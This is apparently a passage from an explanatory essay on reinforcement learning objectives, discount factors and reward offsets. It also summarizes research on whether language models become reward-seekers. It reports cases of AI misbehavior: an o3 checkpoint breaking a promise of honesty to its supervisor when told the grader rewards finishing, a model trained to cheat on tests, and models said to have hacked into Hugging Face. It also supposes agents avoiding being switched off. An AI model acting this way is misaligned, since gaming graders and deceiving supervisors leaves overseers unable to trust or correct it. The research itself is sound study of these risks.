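Some algorithms provably learn a policy that maximizes the objective. One is value iteration, which keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly updates them all. Turner imagines a drug that gives an enormous reward but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration passes that reward back from each state to the states before it until it reaches the agent's current state, and the agent then sets off to get the drug. With such an algorithm, we can infer the agent's behavior from the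 objective, whatever its earlier habits were.

Value iteration requires a known, finite task and, for the usual guarantee, a discount factor below 1. Q-learning learns from experience, so its proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, while the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Differential Q-learning has similar conditions. Proofs for policy-gradient methods with a general network typically show only that learning approaches a point where no small change to the parameters would raise the score, though a much better policy may exist.

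Large networks don't meet the conditions of the table-based proofs, because they have no separate entry for each state. They also can't try every action. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens. Turner adds that a real-world agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so no sensible designer would build one.

The inference can still be right without the guarantee. The diving Hopper used a neural network that met none of the table-based conditions, yet its reward function was a better guide to the diving than its designers' intentions were. The theorems also don't cover motives, so we can't use them to predict whether an agent that always reaches the red goal would follow the goal or the color once someone repaints the goal blue.

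### Where γ and an offset end up

A Q-learning agent stores values that were computed using γ. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has fully learned Routes A and B stores 100 for A and 92 for B (one trip on B, then A forever). After training, it compares these two numbers and takes A, so deleting γ from the program at that point would not change its behavior.

The agent's learned values also include any offset added to the rewards during training. With only the two routes, the offset changes both values equally and the agent still takes A. This could change if the junction also had an exit that ended the run, with a value of 0. If the designer had added −2 to the reward at every step, taking A would be worth −1 even if the agent left immediately afterwards, and B would be worth −71. The agent would therefore take the exit, even when rewards were no longer being computed.

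A policy trained by gradient stores only its tendency to choose each action. If it takes Route A with probability p, the average update changes the log-odds of A in proportion to

p(1−p) × (value of A − value of B).

Over 100 steps, the difference in brackets is 63.4 − 55.5 = 7.9 at γ = 0.99, and 78.8 − 91.3 = −12.5 at γ = 0.995, so the discount factor determines whether training makes the agent more or less likely to take A. An offset adds the same amount to both values and cancels out of the difference. After training, only the log-odds remains. If it is 5, the agent takes A 99.3% of the time. The same log-odds could have come from γ = 0.9, or from a higher γ and a lower payment on Route B. PPO and SAC also train a value network using γ, but the finished policy can act without that network.

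If the payment on Route B rises to 1,000 after training, always taking B becomes worth 583 at γ = 0.99, compared with 100 for A, but both frozen agents keep taking A because nothing updates them. An agent that plans as it acts, like Knox and Stone's grid robot, would switch as soon as its reward model changed. That kind of agent still uses γ after training, and the designer can change the value of γ.

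The harm an offset does to learning can also remain in the policy after the offset is removed. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward, some robots ended up performing worse than random. Removing the constant would not have repaired their policies without more training.

Language models don't fit either case exactly. A model with frozen weights can read that the reward for Route B is now 1,000 and change its choice. It therefore has something like a time preference, which it can apply to options it never saw in training, but this preference need not match the γ its developers used. The effect of adding a constant to the reward once per response is easier to work out, because GRPO cancels the constant before it can affect the weights.

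### Changing what a model believes about its grader

We can't tell from a high score, or from cheating, whether a model pursues reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. The diving Hopper is a reward hacker, but it has no concept of reward. A model is reward-seeking, even though it doesn't cheat, if it considers faking its test results but writes honest code because it decides that a grader would probably notice.

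In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) tried to detect the difference by changing what a model believes. They measure reward-seeking by how strongly a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The measure covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else.

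Højmark and colleagues taught the model about the grader by training it on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, which described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded. Describing the grader in the prompt would not have worked well, since a capable model may recognize a test. One model in their examples reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

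Their early attempts, with one authority at a time, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So they put two authorities in conflict. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses comprehensions, the measure is

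logit R(grader prefers them) − logit R(users prefer them),

where logit R = log(R/(1−R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and in a set of short Python tasks it identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

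| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint mostly followed the preference it attributed to the grader, and often wrote out this choice explicitly in its reasoning.

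The coding tests showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 evaluations and three points of style, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, its preference between them changed little. If training had only made the model more easily swayed by documents, that preference should have shifted too. However, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the checkpoints came from one run.

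Cheating was also associated with reward-seeking in a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results support Christiano's prediction more than Turner's. Part of Turner's essay could still be right, though. It expected thoughts about reward to develop only after other habits had formed, which would fit a trend that rises late in training. The results also don't establish that reward is the model's main goal, because a model can give a grader's wishes more weight than a supervisor's and still care about much else.

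*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a training-course project, reports a failed attempt to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. One course project can't overturn the o3 results, and the two models differ in many ways, but the failure is a reason to doubt that this kind of training always produces reward-seekers. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 paper, describes today's models as "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which goes further than this evidence allows. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so the models must have been generalizing from a pursuit of reward.

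### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Turner noticed one way that training might favor reasoning about reward. If an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills, but both could strengthen a habit of working out what earns reward.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives arguments like this a mathematical form. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

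A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose developers train a model for 1,000 updates. If all of them are on one task, up to 1,000 updates can reinforce a habit specific to that task, and up to 1,000 can reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the updates are spread evenly over ten tasks, each specific habit can be reinforced by at most 100, while the general habit can still be reinforced by all 1,000, provided that what the model learns about graders in one task carries over to the others. Training also reinforces the general habit only if it raises the score. If the grader rewards exactly what the designer wants and the model already does it, thinking about the grader doesn't raise the score any further.

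Training could favor other general motives in the same way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favor about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. So even if we correctly predicted that training selects for high reward, that would not tell us which of these motives the system ends up with, and they may lead to different behavior once nobody is grading it.

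### Testing whether a model inherits its discount factor

The o3 experiments varied beliefs about what the grader rewards but not the discount factor, so they can't show whether a model trained with a low γ becomes impatient in general.

Asking a model to choose between $100 today and $120 in a year would measure its time preference but wouldn't show where that preference came from. The answer may reflect what people have written about money. In training, γ is applied per token or turn, and a year doesn't correspond to any particular number of them.

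Liu et al. and Ma et al. trained language-model agents at different discount factors, and lower discount factors led to fewer turns. But both teams tested the agents on the kinds of job the agents had practiced, where a habit of finishing early is hard to distinguish from a general preference for early reward.

A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same jobs with the same rewards, varying only γ (0.9, 0.99 or 1 per turn). Each setting would need several runs. The experimenters would then freeze the weights and offer the copies unfamiliar jobs, such as one that gives a reward of 1 on the second turn and another that gives a reward of 3 on the twentieth.

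| γ in training | Early job | Late job | Choice if the model applies γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.41 | early |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.48 | late |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | late |

The copies would have to be about equally good at both jobs. In AppWorld, training at γ = 0.95 made agents worse at hard jobs, and an agent that expects to fail has a good reason to avoid the job that pays later. Some of the late payments should involve a wait that takes no extra turns, such as a tool that returns its result a day later. If a copy avoids long jobs but accepts these waits, it has learned to be brief rather than to discount time.

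Testing a reward offset requires a separate comparison, in which one group of copies of the model would get an extra 0.1 reward per turn and another would get an extra constant per job, which GRPO would cancel. If the copies with the per-turn bonus also tried to prolong unfamiliar jobs, or sacrificed quality to avoid being switched off, they would have learned a general preference for running longer. They would have learned a narrower habit if they only padded the kinds of job they had trained on.

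The experimenters could then borrow the method of Højmark and colleagues and use documents to teach some copies that graders reward speed while users want thorough work, and others the reverse. If a copy's patience changed to match what it believed graders wanted, it would be seeking reward, and its apparent discount factor could change whenever its beliefs about the grader did. If patience was the same under both sets of documents but still differed with the γ used in training, then training with that discount factor would have produced a preference separate from reward-seeking.
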